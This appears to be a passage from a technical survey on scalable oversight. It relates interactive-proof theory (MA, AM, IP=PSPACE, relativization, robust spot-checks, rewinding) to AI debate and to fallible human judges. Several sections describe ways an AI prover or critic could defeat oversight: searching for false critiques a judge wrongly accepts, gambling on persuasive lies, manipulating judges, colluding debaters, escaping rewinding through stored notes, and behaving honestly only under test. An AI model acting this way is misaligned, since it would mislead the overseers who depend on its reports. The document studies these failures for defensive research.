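All of this treats human judgement as a black box. A protocol can involve asking a person whether a paper is sound, but it uses no information about how the person decides, so a verdict on one paper carries no information about any other. The worlds with 66 and 49 supporting papers are both possible only because any pattern of verdicts is possible. To do better, a protocol would have to use some known regularity in human judgement. In classical proof systems, the judge has the problem's full definition and can exploit its structure, which is how a single prover can convince a judge of anything in PSPACE. Li and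 colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could do the same with a person, since that would amount to reading the code that implements human judgement. They leave open whether weaker knowledge would be enough. For instance, if people who accept one study almost always accept others with the same design, the judge could learn about many papers from a single verdict, and the bound would no longer apply.

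## What a judge gains from random questions and repeated exchange

When Bob picks a paper at random from the ones Alice cites, he is using randomness deliberately. The idealized judge V follows fixed rules with no randomness, so a prover can predict everything it will ask. A person who finds a summary fair on Monday and unfair on Tuesday is also hard to predict, but this inconsistency is noise in their judgement and has none of the advantages of deliberate randomness.

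A judge who questions a single prover without using randomness can learn only what an NP certificate could have shown. The prover can work out every question in advance and write the whole conversation in one document. The judge then reads it and checks that its own rules would have led to those questions and a favorable verdict. If the judge instead chooses its questions at random, the prover must answer questions it could not foresee.

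### Merlin–Arthur and Arthur–Merlin proofs

In a Merlin–Arthur proof, the prover Merlin sends one message and the judge Arthur then tosses coins to decide how to check it. Goldreich and Zuckerman, in *Another proof that BPP ⊆ PH (and more)*, define the class MA with a checker V(x, w, r), where x is the question, w is Merlin's message and r is the list of Arthur's coin tosses. A problem is in MA if:

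- when the answer is yes, some w makes V(x, w, r) = 1 for every r;
- when the answer is no, every w makes V(x, w, r) = 1 for at most half of the possible r.

Twenty independent checks of the same message cut the chance of accepting a false claim from 1/2 to about one in a million. Also allowing a small chance of rejecting true claims does not change the complexity class.

Coin flips help the judge check claims about rates. Suppose a developer claims that an AI model cheats on 5% of tests, and a critic replies that the rate is 45% whenever the prompt contains a certain sentence. That sentence is Merlin's message. The judge adds it to 100 randomly chosen tests and upholds the critique if the model cheats on at least 25. Whether the true rate is 5% or 45%, the judge is wrong less than once in 10,000 times. Telling 5% from 5.1% with the same reliability would take more than two million tests,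 because smaller differences are much harder to detect.

In an Arthur–Merlin proof, Arthur tosses his coins first and shows them to Merlin, who then replies. A problem is in AM if Merlin has a reply that Arthur accepts for every outcome r of the tosses when the answer is yes, and for at most half of the outcomes when it is no.

This order lets a judge check the rough size of a set too sparse to sample. Suppose an AI system claims that a formula with 300 variables has at most 2¹⁰⁰ satisfying assignments, when it really has 2¹¹⁰. A random assignment satisfies the formula with probability 2⁻¹⁹⁰, so sampling has almost no chance of finding one. Babai and Moran (1988) describe a better method, which they credit to Michael Sipser. The judge uses a simple random rule to sort all the assignments into, say, 2¹⁰⁵ bins, picks one bin, and asks the critic for a satisfying assignment in it. If there are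 2¹¹⁰ satisfying assignments, the bin holds 32 of them on average and is empty with probability at most 1/32. If there are only 2¹⁰⁰, the bin contains one or more with probability at most 1/32. The judge learns the approximate count but not the exact one. There was no known way to prove even the approximate count with one fixed critique.

| Class | What happens | Where it lies |
|---|---|---|
| NP | Merlin sends a certificate | level 1 |
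| MA | Merlin sends a message, Arthur checks it with coins | contains NP, inside level 2 |
| AM | Arthur shows his coins, Merlin replies | contains MA, inside level 2 |
| IP | Arthur and Merlin exchange polynomially many messages, and Arthur may hide his coins | PSPACE |

### How to show that two graphs differ

A graph is a set of nodes with links between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabeling the nodes of one produces the other, and that relabeling is a certificate that they are isomorphic. They are not isomorphic if every relabeling fails, and a graph with 30 nodes has about 2.7 × 10³² relabelings. The claim that two graphs are not isomorphic is a coNP claim, like the claim that a formula is unsatisfiable, and Babai and Moran knew of no short certificate for it.

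Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson found a way to prove by questioning that two graphs have different structures. For example, a ring of six nodes and a pair of separate triangles both have six nodes and six links, with two links at every node.

1. The judge secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs.
2. The judge relabels its nodes at random and shows the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph it came from.
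4. They repeat this 20 times, and the judge accepts if the prover is right every time.

A ring of six is still a ring of six after any relabeling, so the prover can always answer correctly. If both graphs were rings of six, the shuffled graph would be equally likely to have come from either. The prover could then only guess, however much computing power it had, and its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million.

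The judge only has to shuffle graphs and remember coin tosses, while the prover may have to do a very hard computation. But a record of 20 correct answers convinces only people who trust that the judge really tossed the coins and kept them hidden, because the judge and the prover could easily fake it together. By contrast, anyone can check a confirmed critique again without having to trust the judge.

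The protocol would be useless if the prover could see the coins. Goldwasser and Sipser nevertheless proved that any interactive proof with hidden coins has a counterpart with public coins that takes only two more moves. For graphs, the public version relies on the fact that relabeling two non-isomorphic graphs yields twice as many results as relabeling two isomorphic ones, apart from a correction for symmetric graphs. The judge uses the bins to tell these counts apart.

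### Questions the human can already answer

A judge can test an AI critic in the same way when the critic claims to see a difference that the judge can't. Suppose the critic says an update has changed how a model answers medical questions, but the judge can't tell the two versions apart. The judge secretly picks a version at random, has it answer a new question, and asks the critic which version wrote the answer. If the versions behave alike, the critic can only guess, and its chance of being right at least 18 times out of 20 is about 1 in 5,000.

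A high score proves that the versions differ, even if the critic cannot explain how. It does not prove that the new version is worse, and the difference may be trivial, such as a new way of formatting lists. Random relabeling avoids this problem for graphs because it removes every clue except the pattern of links, but nobody has an equally thorough way to shuffle prose.

Another kind of quiz uses planted errors. A person who cannot judge a long new proof can take proofs known to be correct, add errors to some of them, and ask the critic which ones are faulty. Passing this quiz is weaker evidence than passing the graph quiz, which no prover can do except by luck if the two graphs are isomorphic. The planted-error quiz measures the critic's ability, but a critic that passes can still be wrong about the new proof, because that proof's errors may be subtler than the planted ones or because the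 critic may answer honestly only when it suspects a test.

Short quizzes probably cannot settle every coNP claim either. Boppana, Håstad and Zachos showed that if AM contained all of coNP, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. Most theorists therefore expect unsatisfiability to have no short quiz like the one for graphs.

### Ten rounds with one prover

Babai proved that with one prover, ten rounds of questions achieve no more than one round does. Any fixed number of rounds has the same power as AM, where Arthur sends one random message and Merlin replies.

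The proof depends on changing who goes first. Suppose Merlin sends a 100-bit message and Arthur then checks it with coins. Arthur can repeat the check enough times that any particular false message passes with probability below 2⁻¹⁰¹. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible messages, so the chance that any false one passes is below 1/2. Arthur can therefore toss the coins first and let Merlin see them, because often no false message will pass. In an exchange where Merlin speaks, Arthur tosses coins and Merlin speaks again, this swap puts Merlin's two messages next to each other, so he can send them as one.

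Each swap makes the messages longer by a polynomial factor. Ten swaps are harmless, but if the number of rounds grew with the length of the question, the messages would become exponentially long, according to the University of Washington's *Arthur-Merlin Games*.

A ten-round interview of one AI system thus stays inside the second level of the hierarchy, while a ten-move debate reaches the tenth. If the levels differ, as most theorists believe, a short debate lets the judge decide questions that a short interview cannot, even with coin flips and follow-up questions. Even one critique shows the difference. With a critic that never misses a flaw, the judge can decide every coNP question, because the answer is right whenever the critic finds no flaw.

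### Three hundred rounds with one prover

A longer exchange lets the judge check much harder problems. In 1989, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan proved that every coNP problem has an interactive proof with one prover, and Adi Shamir soon extended the result to all of PSPACE. The theorem, written IP = PSPACE, means that a judge can decide the same problems by questioning a single untrusted prover as by watching a debate with polynomially many moves.

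The method turns logic into arithmetic. True becomes 1 and false becomes 0, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. So the formula a ∨ b becomes g(a, b) = a + b − ab, which equals 1 for three of the four assignments. Suppose Merlin claims that all four satisfy the formula. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 101.

1. Arthur asks for a polynomial s(a) that gives the total of g(a, 0) and g(a, 1) for each value of a. The true one is a + 1, but then s(0) + s(1) is 3. To back up the claim of 4, Merlin has to send something else, such as 2a + 1.
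2. Arthur picks a random value for a between 0 and 100, say 10. Merlin's polynomial gives 21.
3. Arthur computes g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 10 + 1 = 11 and rejects the claim.

The polynomials 2a + 1 and a + 1 agree only when a is 0, so this lie succeeds with probability 1/101. With 300 variables, Arthur can't compute the total in step 3, so he asks Merlin for a second polynomial that breaks it down by the next variable. He picks another random value and continues this way for 300 rounds in all. A false claim in one round forces Merlin to make another in the next, unless Arthur happens to pick a value where the true and false polynomials agree. A modulus larger than 101 makes that very unlikely. At the end, Arthur evaluates g once, at his 300 random values.

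In the debate about counting primes, Bob has to know which half of the range contains the false count. Here, no one has to know where the error is, because Arthur picks values at random. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so if Merlin's polynomial is wrong, Arthur will almost certainly pick a point where it gives the wrong value, even though he doesn't know the right one.

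### Why the arithmetic fails for human judgement

At the end of the protocol, Arthur must evaluate the formula at numbers such as 10 and 47, which are neither true nor false. He can do this for a formula like a + b − ab, but not for a human judgement. Suppose the claim is about pages of medical records, numbered in binary, and part of the formula depends on whether a doctor would find a given page worrying. Arthur would need the doctor's opinion of a nonexistent page whose binary digits are 10, 47 and 88.

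The proof of IP = PSPACE does not relativize, which means that it breaks down when everyone has access to an arbitrary oracle. Any proof of the result must have this limitation, because Sipser and Fortnow (1988), in *Are there interactive protocols for co-NP languages?*, had constructed an oracle with which some coNP problem has no interactive proof. The medical archive illustrates the difficulty. If it has 2³⁰⁰ pages and Merlin claims that none would worry a doctor, Arthur can check only a tiny fraction of them. If there is one bad page, Arthur will almost certainly miss it, and Merlin can give exactly the same answers as if it didn't exist. In a debate, Bob names the page and the doctor looks at it.

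Debate reaches PSPACE with any oracle, because the debaters narrow their dispute to a real question and the judge puts only that question to the oracle. In June 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team proposed in *The need to relativise in debate*, a post listed under Irving's name, that results about interactive proofs have to relativize to be relevant to AI safety. The post presents this rule as a heuristic and allows exceptions where the judge is something more transparent than a person. It also treats relativizing as necessary but not sufficient.

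Complexity theorists have reasons to be careful with oracles. The 1988 result led its discoverers to conjecture that some coNP problems have no interactive proofs even without an oracle, and the conjecture was disproved within about a year. Fortnow, in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, concludes that an oracle result can rule out a technique, but he argues against using random oracles to infer anything about computation without an oracle. This warning matters less for oversight, because the judge really does have to consult a person. The more serious doubt is still whether human judgement is as arbitrary as the oracles in these theorems.

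A single prover also saves the judge very little work when the oracle is arbitrary. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) studied computations that query a random oracle up to t times. They proved that no protocol with one prover can cover all of them if the judge's own queries grow more slowly than t, even with many rounds and even if the judge only needs protection against provers with limited computing power.

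Suppose a procedure asks people 1,000 yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of yes answers is odd. One altered answer reverses the result, and a judge who rechecks 100 answers at random has a 10% chance of finding the altered one. With two debaters, as in doubly efficient debate, the honest one points to the altered answer and the judge rechecks only that. The theorem doesn't rule out a single prover if the judge rechecks everything.

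### Conclusions that survive some wrong answers

Proof systems were used in machine learning before anyone tried to get around this limit. In the Merlin–Arthur classifiers that Wäldchen and colleagues introduced in 2022, Arthur is an image classifier that receives only a small part of each image. Either Merlin chooses the part to help Arthur classify the image correctly, or an adversary called Morgana chooses it to cause a mistake. If Arthur does well with both, the parts Merlin chooses must carry real information about the image. Arthur's score provides the evidence, so nobody has to model a human judge.

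Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, returned to human judgement with a single prover. They object that debate needs two equally able AI systems, one of them truthful, and that this may be unrealistic. They instead restrict the computation. A computation is ε-robust, in their terms, if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the result. In the earlier example, support from 66 of 99 papers is robust in this sense and support from 50 is not.

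If a computation is robust, the judge can spot-check it without an opponent. Suppose a conclusion rests on 1,000 human judgements and would stay the same if any 50 of them changed. To make a false conclusion look right, the prover has to misreport more than 50 judgements, and a judge who rechecks 90 at random will find at least one of the misreported judgements about 99% of the time.

The judge cannot read the full record, so it has to ask the prover for individual entries, which the prover could invent. Later questions may also depend on earlier answers. For example, if a procedure asks a doctor about drug doses only after the doctor has diagnosed an infection, the prover could report the doctor's true answer about doses even when the doctor found no infection. Chen and colleagues have the prover first send checksums, which are short summaries of its record, and then prove that each question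 follows from the earlier answers. In their most efficient protocol, the judge consults the oracle about 1/ε times, but it relies on cryptography and is safe only against provers with limited computing power. Another protocol is safe against any prover, but the judge's running time grows with the size of the computation.

Like Li and colleagues, Chen and colleagues defend this restriction by noting that people make mistakes. They suggest achieving robustness through redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against accidental errors but much less against a lying prover. If five people answer each of 1,000 questions and the conclusion depends on one question, changing three of the 5,000 answers can reverse it. That is 0.06% of the answers, compared with 0.1% when one person answers each question, so this kind of redundancy cannot make a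 fragile argument robust.

Another of their protocols instead requires the oracle to be a polynomial of low degree, so that asking for its value at 10 or 47 makes sense again. The judge consults it only once. Any database can be extended to such a polynomial. If a table holds 3 at position 0 and 5 at position 1, the line 3 + 2x extends it, and its value at 10 is 23. Someone still has to compute these extra values from the data, and nobody can do that for a person's opinions. Chen and colleagues see the protocol as a step toward oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. A judge could also replace the person with a trained imitation whose code is known and apply the classical proofs to that, but the proofs would then establish only what the imitation would say.

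### Keeping the choice of checks secret

Spot checks work only if the prover can't tell which answers the judge will recheck. A prover who knew the list of 90 would report those judgements truthfully and lie about the rest. Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, faced this problem when they removed the conversation. In their November scheme, the prover attaches a short proof to a robust computation and updates it after every step, which would suit an AI system that works with a user for a long time. The judge keeps a secret key that determines which answers to check.

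They also proved that robustness alone cannot give everyone this ability. If the check uses no randomness, makes only a few oracle queries and relies only on short public information, a prover can find a false claim that passes. Their proof uses a simple majority vote over a long list of oracle answers.

Secret choices also help in debates. In *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (2026), the debaters simulate a machine that reads its input through several pointers, and the judge secretly follows one of them. With eight pointers, the judge picks one with three coin tosses and has at least a 1 in 8 chance of following the pointer that the prover lies about. Any desired error can be reached with a fixed number of repetitions, so the number of coin tosses does not grow with the input.

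Goldwasser and Kalai show that if the oracle digitally signs its answers, anyone can verify the short proof without consulting the oracle, even when one answer decides the result. This would work well for a database or a laboratory that already produces the answers. It saves little work if the oracle is a person, who has to make and sign all 1,000 judgements before the prover can use them.

### Rewinding the prover

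Unlike the provers of classical theory, an AI system may run on a computer that the judge controls. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, use this to simplify the protocol for robust computations. The prover computes its record of the oracle's answers, and the judge saves a snapshot of the prover's state. The judge might then ask for entry 17, restore the snapshot, and ask for entry 530. The prover has no memory of the earlier question, so it cannot adjust its second answer to fit the first. This puts it in the same position as a prover who wrote down the whole record in advance. Cross-examination in doubly efficient debate relies on a similar idea.

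The judge first processes a description of the computation and can reuse the result for every new input. After that, up to logarithmic factors, its running time depends on the lengths of the input and output and on 1/ε, but hardly on the size of the computation. It makes about 1/ε oracle queries, also up to logarithmic factors. A cheating prover's chance of success is at most 1/3 in one run and at most about one in 500,000 in all of 12 independent runs.

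The protocol needs no cryptography, so it also works against provers with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues consider this an advantage because AI is subjecting cryptography's unproven assumptions to more scrutiny. They cite the recent AI results on the exponential-time hypothesis as an example.

Rewinding fails if the prover can store information somewhere the judge does not restore. An AI agent that can write to a file or send a message could leave itself a note about the earlier question. The guarantee therefore depends on isolating the system completely, a computer security problem that the theorem assumes is solved.

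### A judge that runs the opponent itself

If the honest opponent in a debate is an efficient program, the judge can run it. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, proved that this turns any such debate into a protocol with one prover. The judge answers each of Alice's messages with what the honest Bob would have said, then reaches a verdict by the rules of the debate. A false claim still fails because the honest Bob defeats every cheating Alice.

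Chiesa and colleagues used this to show that debate can't always protect confidential data. Suppose a company wants to prove that it has a molecule that passes certain laboratory tests without revealing the molecule. The judge can rule out a lie only by asking the laboratory to test the molecule, and that request discloses its structure. They first proved that some computations force a single prover to reveal its secret in this way. A debate with an efficient opponent can be converted into a protocol with one prover, so it has the same problem.

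The conversion doesn't contradict the limit that Barbara and colleagues proved, because the judge now does all of Bob's work. If Bob has to repeat a million steps and predict a person's answer at many of them, a judge who runs Bob has to do that too. A separate Bob, like any polynomial-time critic, saves the judge this work but doesn't let the judge solve harder problems. The result does not apply when the honest opponent needs more than polynomial time, as in the debates that reach PSPACE.

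The judge also needs a program known to play Bob honestly. In doubly efficient debate, the theorem specifies one. With trained AI systems, nobody knows in advance whether a given model is an honest Bob, and running it on the judge's own computer doesn't show whether it is. Debate relies instead on the incentive to win to produce an honest Bob.

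## What goes wrong when the judge can be mistaken or persuaded

A person who runs a program on an empty list will rarely be wrong about whether it crashes. People more easily misjudge whether a summary leaves out something important, or whether one step of a proof follows from the last. The theorems so far assume a judge who gets every such question right, or define the judge's answer as correct. Real judges accept some false critiques and reject some valid ones.

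### One false critique is enough

An answer fails if V would confirm at least one critique of it, and the critic chooses which critique to present. A critic can therefore get a correct answer rejected by finding a single false critique that the judge would confirm, even if the judge would turn down every other false critique.

Even a small error rate adds up over many critiques. A judge who wrongly accepts 5% of false critiques will accept at least one of eight independent ones with probability 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. With a 0.1% error rate and 1,000 critiques, the probability is 63%. In the theory, the critic can search through every possible critique. Even if the judge accepted only one false critique in 10⁸⁰, about 20 billion of the 2³⁰⁰ critiques that are 300 bits long would succeed.

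If a judge sometimes accepts invalid critiques, most of the answers it rejects may be correct. Suppose a critic submits eight critiques of each of 100 answers, ten of which are flawed. A judge who wrongly accepts 5% of invalid critiques, and who catches all ten flawed answers, will also reject about 30 of the 90 correct ones, so only a quarter of the rejected answers are flawed. Saunders and colleagues suggested that a critic can safely try critiques it has little confidence in, but that holds only if the judge's error rate is well below one divided by the number of tries.

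Wrongly rejecting a valid critique often does less harm, because the critic can try another. If a judge rejects 30% of valid critiques at random, three different critiques of the same flaw all fail only 2.7% of the time. But when an AI system also chooses the answer, it can exploit these errors too, by giving wrong answers whose flaws the judge tends to miss.

These figures assume that the critic makes its attempts blindly. Training a critic on the judge's approval rewards every false critique that succeeds, which makes such critiques more common. For example, a judge might accept every false critique that cites an official-sounding standard, and no others. If 1% of an untrained critic's false critiques cite one, the judge's measured error rate is 1%. Once the critic has learned to cite one every time, the same judge's error rate is 100%.

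Irving and colleagues saw errors concentrate in this way in a small experiment in 2018. The judge was an image classifier that was given only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, its errors were scattered over many digits. When two debaters chose the pixels, the judge made fewer errors overall, but the successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was especially easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected this was because the rules let debaters reveal only pixels that belonged to the digit, so an honest debater could not show the judge a blank spot where an 8 would have had a line.

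An unreliable judge also makes it harder to train an honest critic. In one experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a critic rewarded for convincing an AI judge of the correct verdict on a solution improved only slowly. The paper suggests that the judge may have been too noisy to give a clear signal or too resistant to changing its first assessment.

### Random errors and shared errors

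Random errors vary from one judgement to the next, so more judges can cancel them out. Five independent judges who are each right 70% of the time reach 84% by majority vote. By Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of judges grows, if they are independent and better than chance. Voting also protects against a critic who tries many false critiques. If each of eleven independent judges accepts 5% of false critiques, a majority accepts about six in a million, and the chance that at least one of 1,000 is accepted is less than 1%.

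Systematic errors are ones that judges make repeatedly and in the same direction. If all five judges share the same bias and always agree, their vote is right 70% of the time, the same as each judge alone. Voting can also fail when the judges sometimes disagree. Suppose each judge is right 95% of the time on half of the questions and 45% of the time on the other half, where most people hold a mistaken belief, so that each still averages 70%. A majority of five is right almost every time on the first half but only 41% of the time on the second, so it also averages about 70%. If a dishonest debater can steer the debate toward the second kind of question, the panel does worse than a single judge, who would be right 45% of the time.

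In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much nine AI judges from seven model families shared their errors. The judges decided how two sentences were logically related, and Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time by majority vote. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than its best member's 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

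Under a formula from survey statistics, k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r are worth k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes. The average correlation in Kohli's panel was 0.39, so its nine judges were worth about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Copies of a single model do worse. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among copies of small Qwen3 models, so five copies are worth about one vote.

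The classical model of the judge can represent systematic errors but not random ones. A different procedure V can represent a judge who is always wrong about certain critiques. Irving, who helped devise the model, has pointed out that a deterministic polynomial-time judge leaves out the variation in human error, and therefore a debater's incentive to gamble. A debater who expects to win 10% of the time by arguing honestly does better with a lie that the judge believes 20% of the time.

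Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a player who is behind may start a large fight that could win the game but will probably make the final score worse. They suggest having the judge give each debater a score between −1 and 1 instead of a win or a loss. If an honest but losing argument scores −0.2 and an exposed lie scores −1, the lie in this example averages −0.6 even if it scores 1 when it works. This scoring requires more information from the judge, and it doesn't help against a lie that the judge reliably believes.

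### Belief bias and persuasion

Irving and colleagues also worried about a debate in which Alice opens with a false statement that the judge already believes. Bob's reply may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Because a debate follows a single line of argument, Bob may never get to establish them all.

People are also prone to belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion rather than by whether it is valid. For example, the argument "All mammals breathe air, and whales breathe air, so whales are mammals" has a true conclusion but is invalid, since the same reasoning would make lizards mammals. A judge who knows that whales are mammals may dismiss a critic who correctly objects to the reasoning.

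The 2018 paper proposed five remedies:

- **Voting:** several randomly chosen judges decide by majority.
- **Weighting:** better judges count for more. Earlier studies had partly predicted people's belief bias from their cognitive ability and open-mindedness.
- **Better conditions:** instructions that ask what people know, rather than what they believe, can raise scores on science tests. Studies disagreed about whether time pressure makes belief bias worse.
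- **Restricting the questions:** researchers find out which questions people cannot judge reliably and do not rely on debate for those.
- **Training:** people learn to judge better, or improve with practice.

Voting removes only the errors that judges do not share. Weighting the votes can also correct a common mistake, if some judges see through it and somebody can identify them without already knowing the answer. Confidence is one possible guide. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), groups of people who weighted their votes by confidence did better after a debate than before it. Restricting the questions helps only with weaknesses that researchers have already found. *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, still lists weighting by confidence, pooling several people's ratings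 and letting raters talk to one another as open problems.

Irving and colleagues argued that above some threshold of judging ability, debate is limited almost entirely by the strength of the debaters. They left open whether people are above that threshold. They also expected skilled debaters to influence belief bias deliberately. This helps if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and does harm otherwise.

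A judge with no prior belief can still respond to how an argument is presented. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) studied techniques such as using far more words than needed and adding professional-sounding jargon. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) distinguishes predictable imperfections in the judge from manipulation, in which a debater finds a "bug" in the human judge or uses bribery or coercion.

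Irving and colleagues proposed keeping statements short, so that a debater would need several to manipulate the judge and the opponent could point out the attempt. They acknowledged that training AI systems to be convincing sounds dangerous. Rewarding both debaters whenever both seem honest would instead let them collude on a consistent set of lies. A contest with one winner gives each debater a reason to expose the other, though the bias that leads a judge to accept a lie may also affect how the judge weighs the rebuttal. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that correct verdicts do not limit what else a debate conveys to the judge.

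### Letting a debater overwrite some answers

Irving points out that if people are systematically biased, the full computation that a debate stands in for can give the wrong result. A perfectly played debate would then reach the same wrong result faster.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposed a protocol that tolerates some of these errors. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob argues that it is false. Bob also gets a new power:

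1. He chooses a rule that marks some of the questions people might have to answer. The rule may mark at most a fraction ε of them.
2. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to people, Bob can replace their answer with any answer he likes.

If Alice's case depends on questions that humans answer wrongly, Bob can mark those questions and correct the answers. He can also replace correct answers with wrong ones. Alice therefore needs an argument that holds up whichever answers Bob changes. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, she can win exactly when such an argument exists.

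For example, Alice might claim that most of 99 papers support a modeling assumption. People judge each paper, and ε is 10%, so Bob can change nine judgements. If people find that 66 papers support the assumption, Bob can reduce the count to 57, and Alice still wins. If they find 55, he can reduce it to 46, and she loses even if all 55 judgements were correct.

Human errors also weaken the spot checks of Chen and colleagues, which rely on the same kind of robustness to catch a lying prover. In the earlier example, the prover had to misreport more than 50 of 1,000 judgements. If human errors already favor the prover on 30 of them, the prover has to misreport only 21, and a judge who rechecks 90 answers catches the lie about 86% of the time instead of 99%.

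Bob's rule has to cover every question that might come up, so he usually cannot write it down. Irving suggests saving a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. Anyone can ask Cliff whether he rejects people's answer to a given question, and Cliff returns to his saved state after each reply. Sampling questions at random shows whether he rejects too many answers. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance. Irving considered letting Bob build the rule during the debate, but did not see how to do it, because different branches of the debate can put the same questions to people. It is also unclear what the protocol guarantees for debaters with limited computing power, who can find and describe only some sets of errors.

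### Which questions count toward ε

A limit of 1% means little until we know which questions it covers. Irving considers two possibilities, the range of questions that people normally answer and the set of questions that trained debaters actually put to them.

People might be wrong on only 0.1% of a million ordinary questions, but that is still 1,000 questions, and debaters could learn to ask mostly those. If Bob can change up to 0.1% of the million answers, he can correct all 1,000 errors. But he can also change people's answers about all 99 papers, and then Alice can't win even if every paper supports her. If the limit instead applies to the questions asked in debates, Bob can change only a few of the 99 answers. The protocol then relies on people being right about nearly all the papers, and they may not be if Alice chose papers that people tend to misjudge. Researchers can at least observe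 which questions trained debaters ask, while they may not know the range of ordinary questions. In both cases, the low error rate is an assumption.

Wei Dai raised a related objection in a comment on the post. In the example, an oracle that can tell whether any program will eventually stop replaces the human judge, and Alice and Bob debate whether one particular program does. Only a tiny fraction of all questions about programs are relevant to that one, so Bob can overwrite every useful answer. Alice then has a very hard time unless she can prove her claim without the oracle. The objection is strongest if ε is measured as a fraction of all possible questions. Measuring it over only the questions in the debate avoids the objection, but then the judge must trust people's answers to questions the debaters selected.

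Dai also asked how anyone could choose ε by experiment, since many of the questions that matter have no known answers to compare with. Irving replied with two suggestions:

- **Compare with better answers.** Larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give more accurate answers, which show how often ordinary judges are wrong. This requires knowing the range of questions, which Irving called hard, and it misses any error that the experts share.
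- **Set ε as high as possible without making the system useless.** Developers raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it a little. Irving conceded that this option "isn't amazing". The resulting ε depends on how robust the available arguments are, and could be smaller than people's real error rate.

Irving's reply did not address the analogy with the oracle. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued that human error needs a much more complex theory. He wrote that some causes produce mostly random errors, while manipulation can push errors in a chosen direction. A single number for ε also leaves out the possibility that a debater can make people wrong more often.

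### Checks with a limited chance of passing a false claim

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed that a judge accept an AI system's claim based only on checks with known limits on their error rates, regardless of how persuasive the system sounds. The judge would also choose the checks, so the system couldn't offer only those it is sure to pass.

Every check needs two numbers. One is q, the highest possible chance that a false claim passes when the judge carries out the check correctly. The other is c, the lowest possible chance that the judge does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, a false claim passes every time the judge makes a mistake, so its overall chance of passing is at most

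q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The judge keeps a score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/q̄, and a single failed check ends the review with a rejection. The judge accepts once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk the judge is willing to take of accepting a false claim. Zhang and colleagues prove that the probability of ever accepting a false claim is then at most δ, even if the AI system adapts its answers to everything that has happened so far.

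With δ at 5%, the score has to reach 20. If q is 1/2 and the judge never makes a mistake, each pass doubles the score and five passes are enough. If the judge gets 90% of checks right, each pass multiplies the score by about 1.82, and the judge needs six passes.

The same idea can protect a judge from a critic who makes many attempts. If every false critique has at most a 0.5% chance of passing its check, the chance that any of eight passes is at most 4%. The judge must choose the random part of each check after seeing the critique, so that the critic has no fixed blind spot to search for.

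Several small checks can be safer than one complete check. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an AI system that claims C is the product of two matrices, A and B. The judge could multiply A and B directly, but might make a mistake. The judge could instead pick a random list of zeros and ones, r, and compare C times r with A times (B times r). If C is wrong, the results differ at least half the time. In the example, a person who multiplies the matrices directly gets it right only 93.8% of the time, so the risk of accepting a false claim could be as high as 6.2%. Five random checks take the same total effort and lower that maximum risk to 3.3%, but the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim falls from 94% to 91%. These figures are calculated from assumed rates of human error rather than measured ones.

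The method works much worse when each check covers only a small part of the claim. For a conference schedule with 100 requirements, a random check may have only a 1% chance of finding a conflict. With δ at 5% and a judge who carries out 90% of checks correctly, Zhang and colleagues calculate that a claim must pass more than 300 checks to be accepted. If every mistake by the judge made a true claim fail, a valid schedule would have almost no chance of passing all of them. For a 90% chance, the judge could make only about one mistake in 2,800 checks.

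Zhang and colleagues' theorem also assumes that someone can justify q and c for the task. For the schedule, q follows from choosing a requirement at random from a complete list. No such list exists for judging whether a legal argument is persuasive or a summary is fair, and the method does not cover contested judgements. Even for simple checks, c is harder to justify because it must hold whatever the AI system has said before. A person's average success rate in an experiment is not enough, because an AI system could arrange accurate answers so that the person is more likely to misread them.

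## Experiments with programs and trained classifiers as judges

A person's average success rate is weak evidence about how they will judge an argument designed to mislead them. If the judge is a program or a small neural network, and researchers already know the right answers, they can let provers try to mislead it thousands of times and count how often the provers succeed. These experiments come closest to the setting of the theorems.

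### Revealing a digit one pixel at a time

In 2018, Irving and colleagues ran debates about images from MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Two debaters see an image the judge cannot see. One names the right digit and the other names a wrong one. They then take turns revealing single pixels of the digit, four or six in all, and cannot misreport a pixel. The judge is an image classifier that scores how well the revealed pixels fit each of the ten digits. The debater whose digit scores higher wins.

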